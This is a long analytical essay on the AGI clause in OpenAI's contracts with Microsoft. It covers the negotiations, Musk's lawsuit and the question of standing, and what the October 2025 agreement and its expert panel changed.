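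Microsoft could wait because it had a working contract and no deadline, whereas OpenAI could lose billions of dollars at the end of December. The AGI clause was the main weakness in Microsoft's position, because a declaration of AGI could still end its access early. Microsoft would have had little reason to ask for the clause's removal if it had been completely satisfied with its contract, so the remark about being happy was probably at least partly a negotiating position.

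OpenAI's interest in an antitrust complaint suggests that the clause gave it limited leverage. The board could not declare AGI without a system it could plausibly call AGI, but OpenAI could file a complaint that summer as long as regulators might dislike the contract. The complaint would have been odd, though, because OpenAI had signed the contract three times and taken more than $13 billion under it.

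### The Five Levels paper

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its employees a five-stage scale for measuring progress towards AGI. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, listed the stages:

- Level 1: chatbots that use natural language.
- Level 2: "reasoners" that solve problems at a human level.
- Level 3: agents that can take actions.
- Level 4: innovators that can make new inventions.
- Level 5: systems that can do the work of an entire organisation.

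OpenAI did not mark any of these levels as the start of AGI. Fortune (2024) asked whether AGI would begin at Level 4, or perhaps at a Level 6 that the company had not yet described. Altman acknowledged the ambiguity in January 2025, telling Bloomberg that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*). A board that might have to declare AGI therefore had as many as five possible points at which to do so.

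OpenAI's researchers had meanwhile turned the scale into a longer document, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities". Wired revealed its existence in June 2025, relying on unnamed sources and a version dated September 2024. The paper described a spectrum of increasingly general and capable systems. It avoided a single definition of AGI, on the grounds that the term was vague and treated progress as all or nothing. Level 1 meant AI that could do a wide range of tasks at least as well as a beginner. Level 2 included tasks that would take a trained expert about an hour. The paper placed most of OpenAI's models at Level 1, with some approaching Level 2.

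Sources told Wired that the relationship with Microsoft was one reason OpenAI held the paper back. Committing to specific statements about what AI could do at each stage might have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI later, which would have weakened its position in the talks. A spokesperson replied that the five levels were an early attempt to classify stages and terminology, and "not a research paper".

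The sources' explanation is plausible. If OpenAI had published the paper in late 2024 and its board had declared AGI a year later, Microsoft's lawyers could have pointed out that OpenAI had recently rated its best models near the second of five levels, and asked what had changed. They could also have challenged the declaration, which depended on a yes-or-no answer, by quoting OpenAI's view that AGI was a poor yes-or-no category. They could have made both arguments whether the document was a research paper or a blog post, so OpenAI's description of it does little to weaken the sources' explanation.

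The paper could also have helped OpenAI. If a later model had clearly reached Level 5 on a scale published years earlier, Microsoft would have struggled to argue that the board had invented a standard to suit itself. In return, OpenAI would have given up some freedom to declare AGI on weak evidence.

OpenAI withheld only the detailed definitions of the levels and its rating of its own models, though an outsider would have needed both to check a declaration. The list of levels was already in the press, and Altman was promoting the central idea himself. In November 2024 he said OpenAI now tried to use levels because the question of whether something is AGI or not had become "too coarse", according to CNBC (2025).

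This is still the clearest reported case of the clause affecting what OpenAI published, although it rests on unnamed sources and Microsoft may not have been the deciding reason. A smaller, on-the-record example came in February 2025. Altman's *Three Observations* (2025), an essay on the economics of AI, calls AGI "a weakly defined term" and describes it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. A footnote says that OpenAI did not intend "to alter or interpret the definitions and processes" governing its relationship with Microsoft. Altman joked that the footnote seemed silly and blamed journalists looking for clicks. But his description was looser than the contract's, and without the footnote either company could have quoted it in a dispute.

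### What the executives said about AGI

When Satya Nadella discussed AGI with Steven Levy of Wired in 2023, he said that all bets would be off if AI turned out to be humanity's last invention. By February 2025 he was much more dismissive. In Patel's podcast interview *Satya Nadella*, he discussed what Microsoft might do with ten times its current AI revenue and argued that economic growth should come first. "Us self-claiming some AGI milestone, that's just nonsensical benchmark hacking to me," he said.

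Patel, the interviewer, estimated that Nadella's benchmark of 10 percent annual growth in the world economy would mean roughly $10 trillion of extra output a year. The reported profit test required only about $100 billion in total. Nadella was talking about the whole industry and did not mention the clause. Even so, Microsoft could lose its rights if OpenAI itself claimed a milestone.

OpenAI had its own safety reasons for moving away from the idea of a single milestone. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it wrote that it used to see AGI as a sudden moment and now saw the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". It argued that if progress is gradual, developers can learn from releasing each system how to make the next one safe. The page has no date, but it was new in March 2025, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which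 studies the dangers of very powerful AI, criticised it in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* (2025).

A contract can set a threshold for something that changes gradually, but the threshold works best when it can be measured, as speed limits work because the police can measure speed. The AGI clause set a threshold without an agreed way to measure it. The more OpenAI stressed how smooth progress was, the more arbitrary any date for declaring AGI would look.

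In June 2025, Altman said that whether you "declare AGI victory in 2026 or 2028" was much less important than the steady rate of progress (AI Magazine, 2025). The date may matter little for the technology, but an earlier declaration would have deprived Microsoft of more years of access to new models.

In August 2025, as OpenAI launched GPT-5, Sam Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". He said that companies defined it differently, and that even a definition based on doing a significant amount of the world's work was flawed because the nature of work keeps changing. The contract's definition has the same flaw. If AI took over bookkeeping, translation and most programming, people would move into jobs that machines did badly. Those jobs would then make up more of the "economically valuable work" that a system had to do better than humans, so the threshold for AGI could rise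 even as OpenAI's systems improved.

Altman also said that GPT-5 fell short of his personal definition because it could not learn continuously. Under the contract, a system that learned nothing after its release could still qualify if it worked autonomously and outperformed people at most paid work.

These remarks did not make a declaration of AGI look imminent. They would suit a company preparing to trade the clause away, since a protection tied to AGI is easier to give up once AGI no longer seems like a distinct event. But Altman may simply have meant what he said, as he had already been talking about levels before the restructuring plan.

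### The memorandum of September 2025

On September 11, 2025, OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) published the same three-sentence statement. They said they had signed a "non-binding memorandum of understanding" for the next phase of their partnership, were working on the terms of a definitive agreement, and remained committed to building the best AI tools and to safety. They disclosed no terms and did not mention AGI.

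A non-binding memorandum records what the parties expect to agree on, and either can usually still withdraw. The existing contract therefore stayed in force, and OpenAI's board kept its power to declare AGI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft reach an understanding over ongoing contract negotiations* noted that the clause's fate was still uncertain. OpenAI had by then committed to buying $300 billion of computing from Oracle, so it needed the new structure, and the investment it was meant to attract, more urgently.

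The companies completed their agreement on October 28, two months before SoftBank's deadline. It let Microsoft keep access to OpenAI's models even after AGI. Fortune (2025) described the nearly year-long negotiations with Microsoft as the main obstacle to the restructuring.

### Safeguard or leverage?

The clause could have worked as a safeguard throughout these months. If OpenAI had built AGI in the summer of 2025, its board could have declared it and kept the system out of Microsoft's licence. Microsoft evidently took this possibility seriously enough to want the clause changed.

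In the reported negotiations, the companies treated the AGI clause as one commercial term among several. The sources describe talks about equity, revenue, cloud contracts and access to technology. None describes a director or negotiator asking how Microsoft's being able to sell AGI would affect the public, or what OpenAI should get for its mission in exchange. The board may have discussed these questions without the reporters' sources hearing about it. If Wired's sources were right, the Five Levels episode also suggests that the clause was treated as a commercial term. A company that wanted a bargaining chip had reason to keep the standard for AGI vague, even though a clear public standard would have made the clause a more dependable safeguard.

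OpenAI's directors could argue that trading the clause served the mission. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, told the Financial Times in December 2024 that they were fulfilling their fiduciary obligation by making sure the company was "well-positioned to continue advancing its mission". On this view, the right to withhold AGI from Microsoft protects nothing if the nonprofit runs out of money before building it. The argument is partly reasonable, and the SoftBank deadline made the shortage of money real. But OpenAI had adopted the clause because it expected to need a rich investor's money, and the same argument would justify giving up any protection once an investor offered enough for it.

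## Could anyone outside the two companies enforce the clause?

OpenAI presented the AGI clause as a protection for humanity, but only OpenAI and Microsoft had rights under the contract. Even so, Elon Musk asked a California court in 2024 to find that OpenAI had already built AGI and that Microsoft's licence did not cover it. He later dropped that request, and in May 2026 he lost the rest of his case because he had sued too late. No court ruled on whether GPT-4 or any other system was AGI.

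### Who can sue over a broken contract

Standing is the right to bring a particular claim to court. The parties to a contract have standing to enforce it. Courts sometimes let an outsider enforce it too, but usually only if the parties meant to give that outsider a right. A term meant to benefit everyone does not identify any particular outsider.

The two companies could have enforced the AGI clause against each other like any other contract term. But the public had reason to worry that OpenAI would build AGI and its board would not declare it, or that the companies would agree to drop the clause. Neither company would have had much reason to go to court over either.

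| What goes wrong | Would either company sue? | Who else might? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft uses AGI after a declaration | OpenAI would | Probably nobody |
| The board declares AGI in bad faith | Microsoft would | Probably nobody |
| The board has AGI but does not declare it | Probably not | An attorney general or a dissenting director |
| The companies agree to drop the clause | No | An attorney general or a dissenting director |

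Charity law requires a nonprofit's directors to use its property for its stated purposes, and a state's attorney general supervises charities on the public's behalf. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in California, so the attorneys general of both states had an interest in it. Neither had rights under the Microsoft contract, but either could have argued in court that the directors were giving away something valuable that belonged to a charity.

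Few other people can bring such a case. California's law against self-dealing, which covers transactions in which a nonprofit's director has a financial interest, allows the attorney general, the nonprofit, and its members, directors and officers to sue. The attorney general can also authorise someone else to sue. Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, tried to sue under this law, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that they could not because they were no longer members (*Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). They had asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to join the case on their side, and named him as a defendant in November 2024 because he had not agreed. They had also asked him to authorise them to sue, but he had not answered by March 2025. Bonta and his Delaware counterpart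 later negotiated conditions on OpenAI's restructuring.

### When a donor can sue

A donor has standing in narrower circumstances, which depend on whether the gift created a charitable trust. A charitable trust requires the recipient to use the donated property for a specific charitable purpose. The donor must have intended to create a trust, although the purpose can be as broad as supporting medical research. A gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust, so someone who simply writes a cheque to a hospital cannot sue over how the hospital spends it.

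Before 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. In 1964 the state's supreme court extended the right to trustees and others with a "sufficient special interest", partly because leaving all enforcement to one official was impractical. In 2005 a California appeals court let a donor sue over a gift to the University of California, Los Angeles. The university had accepted money for a professorship in cardiothoracic surgery but had not appointed anyone qualified to hold it. Gonzalez Rogers relied on both cases in her January 2026 order (available on FindLaw) in Musk's lawsuit.

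Courts limit who can sue to enforce a charity's obligations, to protect charities from harassment. Musk's suit raised that concern because he had founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In February 2025 he and other bidders offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets while he was asking the court to stop OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. Judge Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the offer undermined his claim that the conversion would cause irreparable harm. But Musk had also given OpenAI about $38 million, so few people outside the two companies had a stronger case for being allowed to sue.

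### What Musk said about GPT-4

Musk first sued in a San Francisco state court at the end of February 2024. In the *Complaint* (2024), his lawyers argued that Altman and Brockman had broken a "Founding Agreement" to develop AGI as a nonprofit, for humanity's benefit, and to publish the technology unless safety required otherwise. They described the AGI clause much as OpenAI did.

They then alleged that GPT-4, released in March 2023, "is an AGI algorithm" and so outside Microsoft's licence. They argued that GPT-4 reasoned better than the average person. It had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, in the 99th on the verbal section of a graduate admissions test, and 77 percent on an advanced sommelier exam. They also quoted Microsoft researchers who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

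Exam scores were weak evidence under the Charter's definition, since GPT-4 in early 2024 still needed a person to set up most tasks and check the results. The Microsoft researchers had called GPT-4 incomplete as an AGI system. The lawyers also said that Q*, an unreleased OpenAI model, had an even stronger claim to be AGI, but they gave no test results for it.

Musk also faced the difficulty that the board had not declared GPT-4 to be AGI, and he accepted that the decision was the board's. His lawyers therefore argued that the board was no longer fit to make it. They alleged that after Altman was dismissed and returned in November 2023, he picked new directors with Microsoft's approval, and that these directors lacked "substantial AI expertise" and were "ill equipped by design" to judge independently whether OpenAI had attained AGI. The lawyers made the allegation "on information and belief",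 which means that Musk believed it but could not yet prove it. Text messages that came out at trial two years later partly support him, since they show that Microsoft's executives objected to some candidates and suggested others.

If the court had agreed that the board was unfit to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI, it could have told the nonprofit to find independent directors and left the decision to them. Musk went further and asked the court itself to decide. According to Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI*, he wanted "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence" and is therefore outside Microsoft's licence. A judge or jury would have had to apply a definition with no test to a system whose design was secret, under a contract that Musk did not attach or quote.

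Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent", and that Musk withdrew it in June without explanation, the day before a judge was due to rule on whether to dismiss it.

### How the claim about AGI disappeared

Musk sued again in August 2024, this time in federal court. He now asked the court to declare Microsoft's licence void, arguing that it violated OpenAI's nonprofit mission. If the licence was valid, he wanted the court to decide whether GPT-4, GPT-4T, GPT-4o and OpenAI's later models were AGI and so excluded from it, according to legalpdf's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*. Microsoft was not yet a defendant, although it had the most to lose if the court voided the licence.

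That November, Musk's lawyers, Toberoff and Parkkinen (2024), filed a *Verified First Amended Complaint* that added Microsoft. Its 26 claims included fraud, antitrust violations and breach of charitable trust, but none sought a ruling on whether the licence was valid or whether any model was AGI. The AGI question had been dropped by then, which probably made the case easier to try. Jurors can read old emails and decide whether Altman broke a promise, but they would struggle to decide whether a model outperforms people at most paid work.

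Much of the case now depended on whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. Judge Gonzalez Rogers was inclined to block OpenAI's conversion if they had, but otherwise Musk had no standing to challenge it (Fortune, 2025). In March 2025 she called the question "a toss-up". Musk had emails in which the founders discussed a nonprofit "for the good of the world", but no contract or gift document that set out conditions. She refused to halt the conversion while the case went on, but offered an early trial.

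In October 2025, OpenAI asked the judge to reject Musk's charitable trust claim without a trial, arguing that he lacked standing and that there was no trust to enforce (OpenAI, 2025). She refused on January 15, 2026. She ruled that Musk had standing as the donor, even though he had given the money through intermediaries, and that a jury would have to decide whether he had attached the two conditions he described, that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit.

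Neither condition concerned Microsoft's licence. Musk made all but about $10 million of his donations before he left the board in February 2018, more than a year before the AGI clause existed. A donor can enforce the terms of a gift, but not every later contract the charity signs. Musk's first condition also conflicted with the clause, because if OpenAI had made AGI open source, anyone could have downloaded it, including Microsoft.

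The judge also narrowed the case against Microsoft. She dismissed a claim that Microsoft had interfered with a contract, because it depended on a contract claim that Musk had given up. She also dismissed a claim for unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense), because Musk had given Microsoft nothing.

The remaining claim was that Microsoft had knowingly helped OpenAI's leaders breach their duties to him. Microsoft replied that nobody had told it of any such duties, and that OpenAI had promised in each agreement that the deal would not breach an obligation to anyone else. But Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had wondered in early 2018 whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". The judge thought this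 and other evidence was enough for a jury to consider the claim.

### Too late

The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk wanted up to $134 billion and the removal of Altman and Brockman, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The money was to go to OpenAI's charitable arm. Neither demand would have taken a model away from Microsoft or restored the AGI clause.

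On May 18 the nine jurors found, after deliberating for two hours, that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing. Their role was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The claim against Microsoft failed too. The jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form.

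Such deadlines generally run from when a plaintiff discovered, or should have discovered, the wrong. In her January order, Gonzalez Rogers put the limit for unjust enrichment at two years, so Musk had to show that he had no reason to know of the wrong before August 2022. He argued that he learned the truth in 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became public. But Altman had sent him the proposed terms of the capped-profit company in 2018, and in September 2020 Musk had written publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

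William Savitt, who represented OpenAI, told The American Lawyer (2026) that Musk had tried to turn the case into a "referendum" on OpenAI's adherence to its mission, without standing or any legal or factual basis. The judge had ruled, however, that Musk had standing, and the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had kept to its mission. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No ruling from that court had been reported by early December 2026. Even a successful appeal would be unlikely to produce a decision about AGI, because Musk's lawyers dropped their request for one in 2024.

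### A contract the public could not read

Musk's first complaint shows how hard it was to enforce a contract without having read it. His lawyers argued that GPT-4 fell outside the September 2020 licence, which OpenAI had announced. But that licence was for GPT-3, and Microsoft's right to use GPT-4 presumably came from the 2021 and 2023 agreements, whose terms were confidential.

The lawyers also relied on exam scores, but the contract may already have included a second test, based on profit. The companies reportedly added this test, called "sufficient AGI", in January 2023, though the public learned of it only in December 2024. If the contract required GPT-4 to pass it, the model's bar exam results would have been irrelevant unless it could also earn about $100 billion in profit.

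The lawsuit made the 2019 agreement public in May 2026, a few weeks after the clause appears to have ended. Before the trial, Gonzalez Rogers had let the parties keep exhibits under seal, but said she would reconsider if they used the same documents at trial. While the clause was in force, outsiders could not check how the contract defined AGI or whether the companies had changed the definition.

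Secrecy also made it harder for an outsider to sue in time. Musk obtained many of his best documents, including Scott's email, through the lawsuit, but the time limit for suing could start as soon as he had good reason to suspect a wrong, before he had seen any of them. A plaintiff who waited for proof could easily have been too late, and one who sued on suspicion would have had to guess what the contract said, as Musk did in February 2024.

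The companies had legitimate reasons to keep prices and technical details confidential, but they could have published the AGI clause on its own. OpenAI could also have put the exclusion in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, the founding document it filed with Delaware. That certificate already dedicates the nonprofit's property "irrevocably" to its charitable purposes, and Gonzalez Rogers consulted it when she considered where the public interest lay. Anyone could then have read the exclusion, and an attorney general would have had a public standard to hold the directors to. Microsoft might have refused to invest on those terms, because the exclusion would have been much harder to renegotiate in private.

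## What did the October 2025 agreement change?

The agreement of October 28, 2025 required an expert panel to approve any declaration of AGI and gave Microsoft rights to models made after AGI. Those rights weakened the clause more than the panel did, because Microsoft could have kept using and selling OpenAI's new models through 2032 even if the panel had approved a declaration within a day.

The companies described the contract in a joint announcement but did not publish the contract itself. The version OpenAI posted lists 11 changes, most of them in a sentence or two. The table compares those terms with the earlier ones, some of which are known only from press accounts.

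| Term | Before October 2025 | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares AGI and the expert panel verifies it |
| AGI and later models | Probably no rights for Microsoft | Microsoft has rights through 2032, "with appropriate safety guardrails" |
| Older models | Microsoft probably keeps them | Microsoft keeps them through 2032 |
| Research IP | Access through 2030, probably ending at AGI | Access until verification or through 2030, whichever is first |
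| Exclusivity | Ends at AGI | Ends at AGI |
| OpenAI's revenue share | May end at AGI | Ends when the panel verifies AGI |
| Microsoft's own AGI work | Barred from using OpenAI's research for it | Allowed, with compute thresholds if it uses OpenAI's IP before a declaration |
| Return on Microsoft's investment | Capped | A stake of roughly 27 percent, with no cap |

### Two kinds of intellectual property

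The new agreement extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products by two years, from 2030 to 2032, and included models made after AGI. Microsoft could therefore have put an AGI system into Copilot, which the 2019 exclusion was meant to prevent. OpenAI kept its consumer hardware out of the licence. Field reported that OpenAI was developing a device with the former Apple designer Jony Ive.

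Microsoft's rights to research IP were to end earlier. The companies defined research IP as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems", and included models that OpenAI intended only for internal use or research. They excluded model architecture (the design of the network), weights, the code for running and fine-tuning a model, and data-centre technology. Microsoft kept its rights to all of these. The companies gave no separate end date for those rights, but they probably end in 2032, since a right to use a model is worth little without its weights and code.

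If OpenAI had released a new model through ChatGPT in 2027, Microsoft could have used the model through 2032. Its right to OpenAI's confidential methods for training that model would have expired by the end of 2030.

Press accounts disagree about whether Microsoft gets access to models that OpenAI never releases. Nolan (2025) wrote in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* that Microsoft would not get the weights or core design of research models. Field wrote that Microsoft could access even models meant only for OpenAI's internal use. Lockwood called the distinction between the two kinds of IP unclear in notes on the announcement. Field's account fits the announcement's wording better, because the companies listed internal models as research IP, which Microsoft had rights to, though for a shorter time.

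This meant OpenAI could keep AGI from Microsoft only if the panel verified it and only while OpenAI sold it to nobody, even if OpenAI's directors thought it too dangerous to release. If OpenAI had built AGI in 2028 and used it only for its own research, Microsoft would have had access to the system until the panel verified it. If OpenAI had later put the same system into ChatGPT, it would presumably have become an ordinary model, and Microsoft could have used it through 2032.

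### Exclusivity, revenue and Microsoft's own AGI

Microsoft kept its exclusive IP rights, and Azure remained the only cloud for OpenAI's API, "until Artificial General Intelligence". Altman and Nadella discussed the deal that week on the BG2 podcast, in *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella. A Halloween Special*. Altman said the API exclusivity covered "stateless APIs" and ran through 2030, although the host, Brad Gerstner, had just put the end date at 2032. A stateless API keeps no record between requests, so a customer's software has to send the whole conversation each time. Altman said OpenAI would distribute everything else on other clouds too. The announcement mentioned neither the limit to stateless APIs nor the 2030 date. OpenAI confirmed the stateless limit in a joint statement with Microsoft in February 2026, adding that stateless API calls arising from its work with Amazon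 would also run on Azure.

OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, "though payments will be made over a longer period of time". The companies did not explain whether OpenAI would pay the same total more slowly or keep paying for additional years.

Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI, alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's IP to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, limits based on the amount of computing used for training. The companies gave no figures, but said the thresholds were much larger than the systems then used to train leading models. A limit that high has no effect at first but may matter later. If the threshold were ten times the largest training run of 2025, and developers tripled the size of their runs each year, they would reach it in just over two years. The thresholds made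 it harder for Microsoft to use OpenAI's work to reach AGI first, and OpenAI would need them less once it had declared AGI.

The other terms mostly gave OpenAI commercial freedom. It could develop products with other companies, sell API access to US national security customers on any cloud, and release models with downloadable weights if they met certain capability criteria. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts. In return, OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services.

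The companies used three different triggers in the announcement. Exclusivity lasts until AGI, the compute thresholds apply until OpenAI declares AGI, and the revenue share ends when the panel verifies AGI. The contract may define all three as the same event. If it does not, several months could have separated the first from the last, and each company would have gained or lost money depending on which one counted.

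### What the companies never published about the panel

Under the published terms, the panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, and neither Microsoft nor the panel could start the process. The panel could therefore guard against a false or premature declaration, but not against OpenAI building AGI without declaring it.

The companies left out almost everything else an outsider would need to judge how the panel would work:

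- **Members.** They named nobody and did not say how many experts would sit on the panel, what fields they would come from or what ties to either company would disqualify them.
- **Appointment.** They did not say who would choose the members. If each company chose half, a tied vote could leave the question undecided.
- **Standard of proof.** The panel might have had to decide whether OpenAI had probably built AGI, whether it had certainly done so, or only whether the declaration was reasonable. A reasonableness test would have left OpenAI with much of its old power.
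- **Timetable.** They set no public deadline for a decision, though each month of delay would have kept the revenue share running.
- **Appeal.** They did not say whether the losing company could go to court, or whether OpenAI could submit the same system again.

OpenAI declined to give Field details about how the companies would choose the panel. In the podcast interview, Gerstner said he understood that the two companies would "basically select a jury" that had to make a "relatively quick decision". Neither Altman nor Nadella corrected him, and both praised the idea of having a process. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* also reports that the companies would appoint the panel. This is plausible, since companies often choose arbitrators jointly, but an interviewer's uncorrected summary is weak evidence for it.

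The announcement also refers to a declaration "by OpenAI" without naming the board. After the restructuring there were two boards, one for the nonprofit foundation and one for the company it controls. The choice between them might have made little difference, because nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment written a year after the restructuring.

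Later disclosures added very little. The day after the announcement, Microsoft filed an exhibit with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that reproduces the text it had agreed with OpenAI, not the contract itself. In Microsoft's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), the accounting note on its investment in OpenAI mentions the new agreement in one sentence and does not refer to the panel. In a February 2026 statement quoted by Willison (2026), the companies confirmed that a process for determining AGI existed but did not describe it.

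OpenAI's preparations to go public could have revealed the contract, because a company has to tell investors about agreements it depends on. But OpenAI submitted its draft registration document confidentially, according to its June 2026 post, quoted in MoneyWeek's *OpenAI starts IPO process with SEC filing* (2026). The 2019 agreement that became public at Musk's trial predates the panel by six years.

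Some of this secrecy was unnecessary. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would evaluate its models' alignment and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI published protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the publication of results. Those assessors do a different job from the AGI panel, and far less money depends directly on their findings, but OpenAI could have published similar rules for the panel without revealing anything about its technology.

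### Three cases

The following cases assume that the October 2025 agreement stayed in force unchanged, although the companies amended it in April 2026. In the first two, OpenAI declares AGI on April 1, 2028, and the panel decides on July 1. In the last, OpenAI never declares AGI.

| Microsoft's right or limit | Panel verifies AGI | Panel rejects the declaration | OpenAI never declares AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
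| Models and products | Ends December 31, 2032 | Ends December 31, 2032 | Ends December 31, 2032 |
| Research IP | Ends July 1, 2028 | Ends December 31, 2030 | Ends December 31, 2030 |
| Azure API exclusivity | Probably ends July 1, 2028 | Ends in 2030, according to Altman | Ends in 2030, according to Altman |
| Exclusive IP rights | Probably end July 1, 2028 | No published date | No published date |
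| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Ends July 1, 2028 | No published date | No published date |
| Compute thresholds | Appear to end April 1, 2028 | Unclear: may end April 1, 2028 | No published date |

If the panel verifies AGI, Microsoft loses its research IP rights two and a half years early, and OpenAI no longer has to share revenue on new sales. OpenAI can license its models to other clouds. Microsoft can still use those models for another four and a half years, including the AGI system if OpenAI sells it, and its stake in OpenAI doesn't change. OpenAI presumably still has to buy the $250 billion of Azure services, because the companies did not tie that commitment to AGI.

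How much Microsoft would lose if AGI were verified depends on when the revenue share would otherwise end, a date the companies did not publish. Suppose OpenAI earned $50 billion a year and paid Microsoft 20 percent of it, and AGI were verified in mid-2028. Microsoft would lose $25 billion if the share had been due to end after 2030, or $45 billion if after 2032. Gerstner gave the later date in his interview. Nadella agreed only that the share would run until AGI or "till the end of the term".

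The announcement also does not settle what would happen to money OpenAI already owed. If OpenAI owed $10 billion on its 2027 sales and was paying in four yearly instalments from January 2028, it would have paid $2.5 billion by the time the panel decided, and it is unclear whether Microsoft could collect the other $7.5 billion. Nor is it clear whether Microsoft would have to stop using methods that its engineers had already built into its own models. Microsoft could return documents, but its engineers would still know what they had learned from them.

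If the panel rejects the declaration, Microsoft keeps its research IP through 2030 and OpenAI continues to share revenue. Exclusivity presumably continues too, although the phrase "until AGI" leaves OpenAI some room to argue that AGI has arrived and the panel was wrong.

In their announcement, the companies wrote that the compute thresholds apply "prior to AGI being declared", with no mention of verification. Read literally, this means a declaration by OpenAI would lift the thresholds even if it failed verification. Microsoft could then use OpenAI's IP to build AGI at any scale, while it still had access to OpenAI's research. A careful lawyer would have drafted the contract to avoid this, so the problem may exist only in the announcement. If the contract had the same wording, OpenAI had a strong reason not to submit a weak case for verification.

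The rules on resubmission mattered because, without a limit on repeat declarations, OpenAI could also have kept declaring AGI after each rejection. If it had submitted a system every three months after the first rejection, it would have had ten more attempts by the end of 2030. With a 10 percent chance of a mistaken approval each time, the chance of at least one would have been about 65 percent. This calculation treats each decision as independent, which exaggerates the risk if the same experts made every decision.

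**If OpenAI never declares AGI**, Microsoft's rights expire on a fixed schedule. Its rights to research IP end in 2030, as does its API exclusivity, according to Altman. Its rights to models and products end in 2032, and the companies did not say whether Microsoft could keep running older models in Copilot after that. The only event that ends the revenue share in the announcement is verification of AGI, so, read literally, it would require OpenAI to pay forever. But Nadella's remark about "the end of the term" suggests that the contract has an end date.

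These dates would be the same whether OpenAI had failed to build AGI or had built it in 2028 without declaring it. In the second case, Microsoft would have had full use of the system, exclusivity, and access to OpenAI's research methods for longer than if the panel had verified the AGI. Microsoft would therefore have had no reason to complain, and the panel would have had no case to consider.

### Who gained?

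Microsoft removed the main risk in its earlier contract. A declaration of AGI could no longer cut it off from OpenAI's future models, and OpenAI could no longer end the revenue share without outside approval. Nolan called the panel "a win for Microsoft". The technology analyst Zeus Kerravala told her that Microsoft had traded exclusivity in cloud computing, which it was struggling to deliver anyway, for "technological certainty and long-term IP access". He was broadly right, though Microsoft also kept its exclusivity over the API.

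Microsoft also gained because the return on its investments no longer had a ceiling. The companies valued its stake at about $135 billion. The old ceilings would have limited its return to about $104 billion in 2025, assuming that only the ceiling on its 2023 investment was rising. The comparison is imperfect, because the $135 billion was a value on paper and the ceilings limited actual payments. Microsoft reported that by the end of 2025 it had paid in $11.7 billion of the $13 billion it had committed. Its 27 percent stake was nearer the bottom than the top of the 20 to 49 percent range the companies had discussed, so OpenAI did not concede everything.

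The stake also gave Microsoft less reason to oppose a declaration of AGI. If verification saved OpenAI $10 billion in payments to Microsoft, and OpenAI's value rose by the same amount, Microsoft's shares would gain $2.7 billion. Microsoft would still be $7.3 billion worse off, so it would have preferred that nobody recognise AGI.

The panel arguably helped OpenAI, because an outside check made a declaration of AGI more believable. Under the earlier contract, anyone could have dismissed a declaration as a way to avoid paying Microsoft. Field thought a panel made sense in many ways, because an announcement of AGI could move financial markets and one company should not make it without outside input. But the panel would have added much less credibility if outsiders could not identify its members. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objected that there were no public standards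 or independent oversight, and that the companies with the most at stake were making the decision.

OpenAI's board could also have made a declaration more credible without Microsoft's agreement, by hiring outside experts under the old contract and publishing their findings. The new agreement protected Microsoft against a declaration that outside experts would not support.

OpenAI had bargained for its clearer gains. Microsoft approved the restructuring, which released money that investors had made conditional on it, and OpenAI could work with more partners and buy computing elsewhere. These benefits went mainly to the commercial company. The nonprofit received a stake worth about $130 billion and kept formal control, but it lost its claim to all profits above the caps on investors' returns. Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the nonprofit lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value and called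 the restructuring potentially the largest theft in human history. That estimate depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. If OpenAI never earns enough to reach the old caps, the nonprofit could be better off with ordinary shares.

OpenAI's nonprofit board also lost most of its ability to keep AGI from Microsoft, and Microsoft gained permission to build its own AGI using OpenAI's methods. OpenAI had warned in its Charter of a competitive race that left too little time for safety precautions, and the agreement added a well-funded competitor that the board had no authority over.

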